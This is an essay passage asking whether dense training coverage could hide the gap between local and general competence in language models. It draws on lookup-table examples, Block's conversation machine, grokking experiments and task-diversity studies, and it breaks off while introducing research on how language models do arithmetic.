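# Can dense training coverage hide an AI model's failures in everyday use?

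## What the claim says

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and plans of action by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train a model by running a very large collection of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, so that its predictions fit the examples better. People then use the finished model for tasks that nobody chose in advance. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn skills from data, have long asked how well a model handles tasks unlike its training examples.

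Some researchers argue that everyday use may not reveal whether a model can work through unfamiliar problems. Developers can add training examples close to nearly everything that users ask. A model that is good only at tasks near its examples would then do as well, day to day, as a model that can handle unfamiliar ones, and people would rarely notice which they had. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warned that with unlimited training data an experimenter can "buy" any level of skill at a task, and that this masks how well the system can generalize on its own. *LMD3* (2024), a paper on how a model's predictions depend on the density of its training data, opens with his blunter remark that with the right data and the right test, one can "make a deep learning model fake absolutely any ability". Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks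 Test Shallow Generalization*, consider the objection to their own work on test scores that developers may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include all common tasks in the training data. They call the objection valid, but doubt that even a perfect imitation of this kind would be equivalent in practice to the real ability.

### Training data, coverage and held-out tests

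A model's *training distribution* is the range of tasks and texts it was trained on, together with how often each kind occurs. Recipes for lentil soup may occur thousands of times, while instructions for servicing a particular loom may occur once or never. *Coverage* is the share of users' tasks that have a close match in the training data. It depends on the users as well as the data, so a model with high coverage among programmers may have low coverage among loom mechanics. Coverage can also fall while the model stays the same. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a tool whose users' preferences vary over time.

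The *covered region* is the set of tasks close enough to training examples for the model to succeed by staying near them. *Local competence* is skill that works in the covered region but fails outside it. *General competence* comes from a procedure that also works on tasks unlike the training examples. *The gap* is the difference in performance between the two kinds of competence, and it appears only outside the covered region.

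Researchers usually check whether a model generalises, meaning whether it succeeds on items it has not seen, with a held-out test. They set part of the data aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes much of machine learning as a competition on fixed tests of this sort, and adds that how far the results carry over to real-world data is controversial. One reason for doubt is that both parts of the data come from the same distribution, so a held-out item is likely to resemble some of the training items closely, and even more closely if the training data contain reworded copies of it. A good score therefore shows that the model did more than store its training items, but not that it can handle items unlike them.

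Chollet also distinguishes success on cases that are new to the system from success on cases that are new to both the system and its developers. A developer who studies what users ask and adds matching training examples can produce a model that succeeds on many cases it wasn't trained on, even though none of them would have surprised the developer.

### A table and a procedure

Arithmetic gives the clearest example. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. One program stores the sum of every pair in a table and looks up the answer. Another adds the right-hand digits, carries if necessary, and then does the same for the left-hand digits. Both return 132 for 47 + 85, and no test limited to these pairs can distinguish the two programs.

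If the entry for 47 + 85 is deleted from the table, an examiner who draws 100 sums at random has about a one per cent chance of drawing that pair, so both programs score full marks in roughly 99 tests out of 100. When the pair does turn up, the table still scores 99, and most examiners would put the error down to a slip. Asking for 347 + 285 reveals the difference in one question, because the procedure returns 632 after three columns and the table has no entry for that sum.

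The covered region here is the set of 9,999 stored pairs. The table has local competence because it can answer only those pairs, while the procedure has general competence. Both answer nearly every question in the original test correctly, but only the procedure can answer three-digit sums.

The example is a small version of one in the computer scientist Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). Levesque imagined a person who cannot add, shut in a room with one of two books. Book A lists the sum of every possible series of twenty ten-digit numbers (Levesque thinks no such book could physically exist). Book B gives a short column-by-column procedure. He takes it as uncontroversial that the person with Book A is not adding, however it looks from outside the room, and he claims that a person who memorises Book B has learnt to add.

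### What an average score can hide

The point about the deleted entry holds for any model and any kind of task. Suppose that a task drawn at random from everyday use falls in the covered region with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and that the model gets every task there right. Let $r$ be its error rate on all other tasks. Its average error in use is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 + \varepsilon \cdot r \;=\; \varepsilon r \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

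because $r$ cannot exceed 1. A model that fails at everything outside the covered region has an average error of $\varepsilon$. A model that fails at nothing has an average error of zero. For the table with one missing entry, tested on two-digit sums, $\varepsilon$ is 1/10,000. However wide the gap is, all of it has to fit into that last $\varepsilon$ of the score.

Real models also make mistakes on familiar tasks, which makes the examiner's job harder. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one per cent. A model that gets every covered task right and every other task wrong then has an average error of exactly one per cent, and so does a model that fails one task in a hundred of every kind, familiar or not. An examiner could tell them apart by looking at which tasks each got wrong, but not from the score alone.

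The bound follows from simple arithmetic, but it covers less than it may seem to. $\varepsilon$ depends on the tasks users actually bring, so it changes when a firm sells the same model to a new trade. The bound also counts all errors equally. If a failure outside the covered region does as much harm as a thousand ordinary failures, then when $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, such failures can do as much harm on average as an ordinary failure on every task. And even if the average error is low for each user, there can be a great many failures across all users.

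A lookup table is only a rough comparison for a trained model, which can usually fill in between its examples. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, gave an example of local competence in a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units whose connection strengths change in training. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 adjustable connections, on 10,000 points from a sine curve, a regular wave, with x between −5 and 5. They then tested it on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. The network predicted as well as the sine formula itself within the training range, but its predictions went wrong outside it. In a companion experiment, they trained a network to continue waves of between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out waves of exactly 3 and 4. The network continued waves of 3 and 4 cycles correctly but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Unlike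 the addition table, it could fill gaps within the range of its training data, though it could not extend beyond that range.

Hasson and colleagues then retrained the first network on 30,000 points spread from −15 to 15. Beyond the original range, they replaced the sine wave with a random wandering line that follows no formula. The network now predicted new points accurately over the whole range, including the two thirds where the sine formula would have been wrong. They conclude that dense sampling turns the problem of going beyond the data into the easier one of filling in between data points, and that a network's inability to go beyond its data matters less and less as the data widen. This is perhaps the nearest thing to a direct statement of the claim in the scientific literature. However, the paper is weak evidence about language models, because the network in its main demonstration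 takes only one number as input, and ten thousand points are plenty to cover a line.

### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers had the idea behind this claim long before large networks existed. Descartes wrote in 1637, in a passage Chollet quotes, that machines might do some things as well as people but "would inevitably fail in others", and that these failures would reveal a lack of understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that would not have these failures.

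Block's programmers begin by listing every conversation that a person could type within an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in that time. To make the responses convincing, the programmers might write them all as one imagined person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

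Such a machine, Block writes, "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. He was arguing against a behaviourist view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one hears. The machine has that capacity but, he argues, no intelligence, so whether something is intelligent must depend partly on what kind of internal processing produces its behaviour. He answered the complaint that he was changing the meaning of "intelligence" with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

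*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to the argument, places the problem in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than in the nature of its internal processes. Block himself considers another objection, that a machine with last year's list could not discuss this year's news. He replies that an intelligent castaway could not do so either, and that the programmers could update the list from time to time. Block's argument needs the machine to be possible only in principle, so the updates don't weaken it, but a company that relies on coverage would have to keep paying for them.

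Unlike the models in the coverage claim, the machine has a complete list, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and no question asked within the hour can expose it. Block could therefore draw a conclusion only about what intelligence is. The coverage claim concerns models whose data are dense but incomplete, and whose failures somebody could observe by testing the right inputs. Whether that claim is true does not depend on how one defines "intelligent".

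### Three steps

The claim combines three assertions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

For the claim to hold, developers must be able to collect, buy or generate training examples that closely match nearly all the tasks people bring. Researchers can check this by comparing records of use with training data, provided they measure closeness without looking at whether the model succeeded. If they count every success as proof that the task was covered, the claim becomes true by definition. *LMD3* attempts an independent measure by estimating how densely the training data lie around a given text. In experiments with pretraining data (the bulk text used in a model's first training stage), this density accounted for a significant fraction of the variation in how well the model predicted texts.

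The claim requires a model's competence to stay local, meaning limited to tasks that resemble its training examples, even when those examples are dense. Dense examples don't prevent a model from learning the general procedure behind them, and for addition that procedure takes far less space than a table of answers. *Artificial Addition*, an essay in the form of a parable, mocks people who know no way to build an adding machine except by storing arithmetical facts, and who hope that enough facts will produce "real addition" in the network. That hope is absurd for a lookup table, but it is an empirical question for a network whose internal workings change during training. Leech and colleagues, reviewing research up to January 2023, already treated it as accepted that networks can learn generally useful representations from simple tasks. Researchers can test for local competence by setting tasks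 that no training example resembles.

Lastly, failures have to go unseen in practice. The $\varepsilon$ bound makes this plausible for average scores, but users see particular answers. Whether they notice a wrong one depends on how often the rare kinds of task come up and whether anyone checks the answer or suffers from it.

The claim requires both dense training coverage and a model that is competent only near its training examples. Such a model fails visibly in everyday use if coverage is patchy, and a model that has learned a general procedure doesn't have this weakness to hide. Even when both conditions hold, one serious failure may be enough to reveal the weakness.

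### Between memorising and reasoning

So far the table has stood for memorising and the procedure for reasoning, but most of what a trained model might be doing lies somewhere between them. If the program has a rule for swapping the two numbers, 5,050 stored sums are enough to cover all 10,000, and it can recover the deleted 47 + 85 by looking up 85 + 47. A second rule could handle a missing entry by taking the sum whose second number is one smaller and counting up one. If the program may apply this second rule only once, it can fill an isolated hole and reach just past the edge of the table, to 62 + 100. If it may apply both rules as often as it likes, it is in effect counting, and will eventually reach 347 + 285. The same two rules therefore produce local or general competence, depending on how many times the program may apply them.

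A system can also have only local competence without storing answers. A column adder built for exactly two columns works out every two-digit sum correctly but, like the table, cannot add 347 + 285. General procedures also contain memorised pieces. Levesque's Book B opens with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums, which the person in the room looks up. The remaining instructions explain how to combine these lookups and carry from column to column. As written, they apply only to twenty numbers of ten digits each, and somebody would have to amend them for eleven-digit numbers. Finding stored answers inside a system therefore reveals little about whether its competence is local, and one has to find out how far from its examples the system keeps working.

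Chollet marks four levels along this scale. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position does not generalise. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it. For example, a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can tell them apart in new photographs. A robot with broad generalisation could make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet's only examples of it were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

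In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 treats generalisation as a continuous spectrum rather than a set of levels, measured by how far a system can go from what it has seen and still be correct. If that is right, the covered region has no sharp border, and what counts as outside it is partly a matter of choice. Better local rules would also widen the region even if the data stayed the same. According to shash42, models in coding cope with many requests that lie off the training distribution, especially requests that combine things the models have seen. Such a request is outside the covered region if the region includes only individual examples, but inside it if the region also includes their combinations. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about whether the model left its covered region.

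There are three positions on the claim. The first is that dense coverage hides the gap between local and general competence, so a model may be competent only on tasks close to its training data without ordinary use showing it. The second is that dense and varied training itself produces general competence, which leaves little or no gap to hide. The third, close to shash42's, is that real use is too varied to cover, because the kinds of task people can describe multiply combinatorially and each success tempts people to try something further from the training data, where they find new failures.

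## The case that dense coverage hides the gap

In 2019, Chollet accepted that skill at chess is fair evidence of a person's intelligence, but argued that it isn't fair evidence of a machine's. A person has to learn chess, which takes abilities that are useful for many other things. Developers can give a machine the skill without those abilities, either by writing a solution into the program by hand or by adding training data until the program has encountered something close to every situation in the task.

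He illustrates the use of data with a program that stores situations in a lookup table, grouping similar ones together. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action recorded there. How far it can generalize depends on its rule for judging similarity, which more data doesn't improve. Yet the program can master any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, such as a video game. They only have to sample the game's situations densely and record a good action for each, and the program would also pass a held-out test.

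Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar to this table, but he considered it impractical to sample densely enough for high-value uses in the real world. He cited work in which 30 million driving situations were too few to teach a model to drive. His argument applies to ordinary use of language models only if developers can now sample most of what users ask for, a premise he rejected at the time.

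### How developers build coverage

The oldest method is to collect more text and select it better. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the website of the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, gives some idea of how much this helps. It combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections came from scrapes of the whole web, and their makers used trained filters to pick out text likely to improve a model. At the largest amount of computing tested, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. However, the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the ten tests were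 fairly easy. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of the web, so the result reflects better selection more than the addition of new kinds of data.

One odd result in the experiment fits the coverage view. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the 2019 collection. The experimenters suggest that little of what a model learns from such text may carry over to multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. However, they extrapolated the Pile's figure, and they expect the Pile to overtake the 2019 collection in larger models.

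Where the web has too few examples of something, developers can have models write more, often by altering existing ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described how developers do this for competitive programming in Patel's interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). They gather every contest problem they can find, generate variants, and train on all of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* lists augmenting internet text among the ways developers now improve their data. Some variants will pose the same problem as a test question in different words, which may raise the model's score on that test.

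Developers also pay people to write examples. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) says billions of dollars go to PhDs, doctors and other experts, who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. He puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at about $1 billion each, and as far as he can tell, most of it comes from large AI developers. He writes from experience in the field and says he offers no detailed evidence.

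For tasks that consist of actions, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. An *RL environment* is a simulated task with an automatic check of success. According to Millidge, many environments are near-exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, and developers add recordings of people carrying out most of the common uses. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies whose environments teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Developers need the copies because Amazon would block a thousand instances of a model practising on its real checkout page, as Patel explains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Software projects are much easier to copy, and he thinks this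 is one reason models improved faster at programming than at using ordinary applications. In January 2026 the industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reported that the leading developers were concentrating on expanding RL.

Finally, developers can train on what users do. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the model behind this feature learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. A system like this covers its users' tasks almost automatically, because those tasks are its training data. But Patel presents it as one of very few such cases, and complains that developers discard most of what their models could learn from real work.

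### The over-practised student

At the end of 2025, several people who build or follow these models described the results in similar terms. In *AI in 2025*, Gavin Leech (2025) wrote that models had improved at some things their developers had optimised for, such as coding, vision and benchmarks (standard tests), but had not hugely improved at everything else. He thought this was consistent with training that was "bringing more things in-distribution rather than generalising very far". He divided apparent progress into real gains in general capability, hidden contamination of the training data with test material, "benchmaxxing" (drilling a model on a small set of fixed examples) and "usemaxxing" (drilling it by RL on a small set of narrow tasks). He thought a quarter each was reasonable, "with low confidence". The split is not based on measurement, and he still attributes a quarter of the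 progress to general capability, which a stricter believer in coverage would deny.

Leech reports one relevant measurement, from a method called ADeLe that scores a model's abilities separately. The standard deviation across abilities was 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 0.83 for GPT-4. For o3, a later OpenAI model trained with much more RL, it was 0.89, and o3 scored lower than its predecessor on 11 per cent of abilities. If RL had mainly been filling in scattered patches, one might have expected a larger increase in the spread from GPT-4 to o3.

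In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, explained how the patches could form. A program can almost always check a benchmark's answers, so developers can easily train on similar tasks. He wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form" and described teams building training environments close to the narrow sets of tasks that benchmarks cover, until the model's skill rises sharply in those areas.

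Sutskever described two students who practise competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought the models were like the first student, only more so. He suspected that developers, perhaps without meaning to, took ideas for RL environments from the tests on which they wanted good scores.

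In these accounts, dense training hides the gap from people who read test scores, but people who use the models can still see it. Sutskever was trying to explain why models with such high scores had so little economic effect, and he gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Leech found the models of 2025 much more impressive than those of 2024 but not proportionally more useful. Both accounts support the idea that competence stays local, but not the idea that the models' failures go unseen in practice. For that to happen, developers would have to cover everyday work as thoroughly as they cover tests.

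Karpathy's account of programming comes closer to that. In his talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* in April 2026, he said that the coding models of December 2025 had changed how he worked. Their code kept coming out fine, until he could not remember when he had last corrected it. He still attributed the models' unevenness to their training, saying that users "fly" where RL has trained the model and struggle outside the training data. He thinks the models are strongest where success is easy to check and the developers care about the task. A programmer whose requests all fell in such an area would have little chance to notice the model's limits.

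Developers pay to train models to use particular programs, and Patel took this as a sign that they expect models to go on generalising poorly. People do not rehearse every program they might need at work, he reasoned, so a model that was close to learning as people do would not need to either. He considered the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer, and he accepted it for common tools such as browsers. This concession weakens his argument considerably, since an employer may well pay to train staff who could have worked out the software for themselves. He still argued that most jobs need too many company-specific skills for anyone to build them in beforehand, which also counts against coverage.

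By June 2026 Patel had softened his view. He called it "an open empirical question" whether RL on checkable tasks generalises far enough, and wrote that such training was producing agents that could work out how to approach unfamiliar problems. Sutskever had qualified his remarks within days of the interview, saying he expected current methods to keep improving models, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

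Patel quotes Millidge at length and interviewed both Sutskever and Karpathy, so the agreement among their statements partly reflects a shared conversation. Counting them as separate confirmations would be a mistake.

### Whether a hidden gap matters

Some people who accept that dense coverage hides the gap think it will cause trouble later, while others think it hardly matters. Millidge's essay offers support for both views. He imagines two children of equal aptitude taking an exam, one from the jungle and one whose parents have drilled it for that exam since birth. The drilled child does far better, even if it has never seen the exact questions. He compares the children to two models with nearly identical designs. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Alibaba's later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama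 2 is probably better on obscure forum posts from 2008, just as the jungle child has better jungle skills, but Millidge thinks people are quite right not to care about that advantage.

The pragmatic version of this view is that if training covers the tasks people actually have, a weakness elsewhere doesn't affect them. A commenter on a repost of Millidge's essay offered a forecast in which companies find a valuable skill that models lack, build data and environments for it, include them in the next big training run, and then start again with another skill. The commenter thought this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models remained far less efficient learners than people, but was unsure whether this or Millidge's more sceptical picture was closer to the truth. Chollet accepts the underlying principle that skill at a task is a perfectly good measure of success when people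 only want the system to handle the task as first specified.

The best argument for the pragmatic version comes from *Direct-fit to nature*. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, who trained the sine-wave networks, propose that brains also succeed by dense sampling. They see evolution as a blind process that fits organisms to their surroundings, and think learning may work in a similar way. A brain adjusts an enormous number of connections to an enormous stream of experience. It can then act well by filling in between the situations it has met, without extracting the simple rules that scientists look for. If they are right, much of what people do well falls inside the region their own experience covers, and it would be odd to reject a model for having the same limitation.

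The difference in the amount of data is a problem for the comparison. Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used to train a language model and knows much less, yet would not make some of the mistakes that models make. A defender can reply that evolution did part of the sampling before the child was born, and Sutskever himself thinks evolution may give people an edge. Hasson and colleagues treat direct fitting as the foundation of higher thought but leave open how such thought arises from it. Their argument therefore supports the pragmatist most on perception and habit, and least on tasks that people do by following an explicit method, such as adding long numbers on paper.

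People who hold the worried version expect that someone will eventually need the model outside its covered region. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. This was hard to predict from its wins against the best players, perhaps because those players did roughly what its training had prepared it for. A model that works well for cooperative users might be just as vulnerable to people who look for its weak points.

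Patel worries for a different reason, that some tasks are hard to simulate. Nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which action won it, and the result may take months or years. If competence stays close to the training data, models will be weakest at such work, however good they become at spreadsheets. Millidge is concerned about forecasts. Because developers need so much handmade data, he suspects that their models still lack the core of learning that human-level AI would require, and he moved his expected date for such AI slightly later. A forecaster who mistook skill gained from handmade data for general ability would expect too much, even if no user ever met a failure.

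The pragmatist and the worrier disagree about how much the tasks outside training coverage matter, and about whether developers can extend coverage as fast as people's work changes.

### Evidence that fits both kinds of competence

Much of the evidence for this view has the same form: developers added data for some task, and models got better at it. That is what one would expect if competence is local, but one would expect it of general competence too. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how little such an observation can settle. Let $L$ be the hypothesis that a model's skill in some field is local, $G$ the hypothesis that it is general, and $E$ the evidence. Then

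$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid G)}\cdot\frac{P(L)}{P(G)}.$$

Suppose added data is certain to raise the score if skill is local, and 90 per cent likely to raise it if skill is general. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely and then sees the score rise should raise the probability that skill is local from 50 to about 53 per cent.

Karpathy says he read on the internet that OpenAI's models improved greatly at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at the company had added a huge amount of chess data. If the story is true, it is an example of what Chollet calls buying skill. Within a few dozen moves, most chess games reach a position that no recorded game contains, so a model that plays whole games well must choose good moves in unfamiliar positions. The improvement doesn't show whether the model does this by borrowing moves from similar positions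 or by working out what each move leads to.

The same problem affects Millidge's proposed experiment, which would train model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each of those years to see where the gains came from. He would have bet on the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this experiment in which data accounted for more of the gain, though it left out the machine-written and expert-written examples he mainly had in mind. Even a full-scale result in his favour would show only where the skill came from, not how far it extends.

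Failures seem to be better evidence. In his April 2026 talk, Karpathy said that the best models advised walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is the right answer to most questions like this because the distance is short, so a model that stays near its examples would recommend it and overlook that the car has to come too. This is some evidence for local competence, although people who reason well also fall for trick questions. But it also counts somewhat against the claim that dense coverage hides failures in everyday use, because the question is about an ordinary errand and anyone can see that the answer is wrong. Such examples also stop being useful quickly, because once developers have added examples of a question, a correct answer to it no longer helps to tell the two kinds of competence apart. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry",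 for instance, and Karpathy thinks developers have since patched that.

Leech comes close to making the view true by definition. He writes that the research mathematics that models contributed to in 2025 was all still in-distribution "in the broad sense", because it consisted of new implications of existing facts and techniques, and he adds that most mathematics probably fits this description. By this standard, a model could prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove and still count as in-distribution.

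## The case that dense and varied training produces general skill

People who hold the rival view accept that developers have covered most of what users ask. They doubt that a network trained on so many varied examples would still depend on how closely a task resembles one it was trained on. They argue that, past some point, a general procedure takes up less of the network than many narrow rules, and that training favours whatever takes up less. Dense and varied coverage would then remove the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks rather than hide it.

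In 2024, the essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* called a view like this most people's default, because people seldom notice a model reasoning badly in everyday use. That experience can't settle the matter, since people would also seldom notice bad reasoning if dense training coverage were hiding it. The essay also cited proofs that a transformer, the network design behind language models, can in principle reason generally if it writes out intermediate steps. The proofs show that suitable network settings exist, but not whether training finds them. Better evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers control exactly what the network is trained on.

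### From memorising to computing

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, 90 + 10 is 3, and the full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition and about eleven other operations, using part of the table for each operation and testing on the rest.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training entries correctly but did no better than chance on the other half. Little changed until about step 100,000, when its accuracy on the unseen half began to rise. That accuracy was close to perfect by about step 1,000,000. They named this late jump "grokking".

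The network could not have filled in the missing entries simply by using neighbouring ones, because it received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 46 is next to 47. In some of the networks trained on addition, Power and colleagues found that the weights for the 97 symbols formed a circle, which matches the structure of the problem. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that a later analysis worked out one such network's algorithm in a form people can follow.

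*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the change. Early in training, a network behaves much like a fixed rule for comparing inputs. The paper proves that such a model, if it treats all the symbols alike, can't do well on modular addition until it has seen at least a constant fraction of the addition table. Later in training, the network computes the answer instead of relying on similarity, and it can then generalise on this task from substantially fewer entries.

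The long delay comes mostly from scarce data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on only 1,882 of the 9,409 addition pairs because networks trained on a larger share generalise without first memorising. This supports the rival view, since developers who cover a field densely would be creating the conditions in which a network learns a general procedure soonest.

There are two reasons for caution. First, these experiments test the network only on entries withheld from a finite table, like the deleted 47 + 85 in the first section's example. Nobody can ask the network about a ninety-eighth symbol, so the experiments have no equivalent of 347 + 285. Second, dense training did not always produce a general procedure. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even networks trained on 95 per cent of the table memorised the entries and found no pattern within the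 100,000 steps allowed. An examiner drawing questions from that whole table would have seen about 95 per cent correct answers from a network with no general competence.

### When a procedure becomes cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turn the idea that procedures are cheaper into a theory that makes predictions. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that the network minimises

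$$\text{error on the training examples} \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising mechanism has to change for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow. A mechanism that computes the answer already handles the new example, and its efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

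As a great simplification of a real network, suppose that storing each example takes one unit of capacity, while a procedure that handles them all takes 2,000 units however many there are. Storing 500 examples would take less capacity than the procedure, but storing 10,000 would take five times as much.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two effects that they believed nobody had reported, and then observed both. When the training dataset was near the critical size, a network settled on a mixture of the two mechanisms and reached only middling accuracy on unseen items (83 per cent in the example they show). A network that had already found the procedure went back to memorising when they continued its training on a dataset well below the critical size, an effect they called "ungrokking". If anything similar happens in language models, a developer who drills a broadly trained model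 on a narrow set of tasks could destroy general competence it already had.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues switched it off for their best-known run. Something else in training must sometimes favour compact solutions too. These networks are also very different from a language model, which learns thousands of skills at once from text that mostly follows no exact rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could help developers who are running out of text, since longer training on the same data might turn memorisation into understanding. This extrapolates from tasks such as modular addition, and the theory gives a reason to doubt that it holds for every skill. If each skill has its own critical size, a model could have a procedure for adding numbers but only scattered examples for servicing looms.

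### Density and variety

So far the network has been trained on a single task, and only the share of that task's table it saw has varied. Developers also have to choose between more examples of the same tasks and a wider range of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on $M$ different hidden rules, with a fixed total of 128 million sequences, and then tested them on rules not used in training. Each rule multiplies the eight numbers in an input by eight fixed weights and adds up the results. A transformer reads up to 16 inputs in turn, each followed by its output with some random noise, and predicts every output from the examples before it. The transformer's own weights don't change while it reads, so it has to work out the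 rule from the prompt.

The advantage of this set-up is that mathematics supplies the ideal form of each kind of competence. The best possible local method assumes that the hidden rule is one of the $M$ training rules $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples $(x_j, y_j)$ so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

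where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best general method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique:

$$\hat w_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ contain the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training rules do not appear in this formula.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the local method, doing very well on rules from its training and badly on new ones. With more rules it began to beat the local method on new tasks, with the decisive change between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, training on more sequences per rule made the transformer more like the local method. Above it, the same extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though the local method would have scored better on the training objective.

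More data can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on how varied the tasks already are. If language models behave like these transformers, training on the variants of contest problems that Sutskever described would improve a model's general problem-solving if it had seen enough kinds of problem. Otherwise, it would improve the model's performance on problems similar to those in its training.

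The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 16,000 rules for eight inputs to 33,000 for sixteen and 66,000 for thirty-two. The number of rules needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially. This is probably the section's best argument for the rival view. If the same were true of language, a model could become general long before developers had covered everything, and their coverage would be more than it needed.

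But the new rules came from the same family as the old ones. Raventós and colleagues call them fundamentally new tasks, which is fair if the comparison is with a list of 32,768 known rules, but no transformer trained on straight lines was tested on curves. In their smaller transformers, adding capacity raised the threshold, presumably because a bigger network can memorise more rules before a general method works better. They also say it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them. So nobody can say which side of the threshold a language model is on for a given kind of work, or whether there is a single threshold.

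### Arithmetic by partial rules

Addition should be an easy case for the view that dense and varied training produces general skill, because the web is full of sums and the procedure for doing them is short. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, the larger with 70 billion weights) to see what they had learned. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one internal component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to find which components affected the answer.

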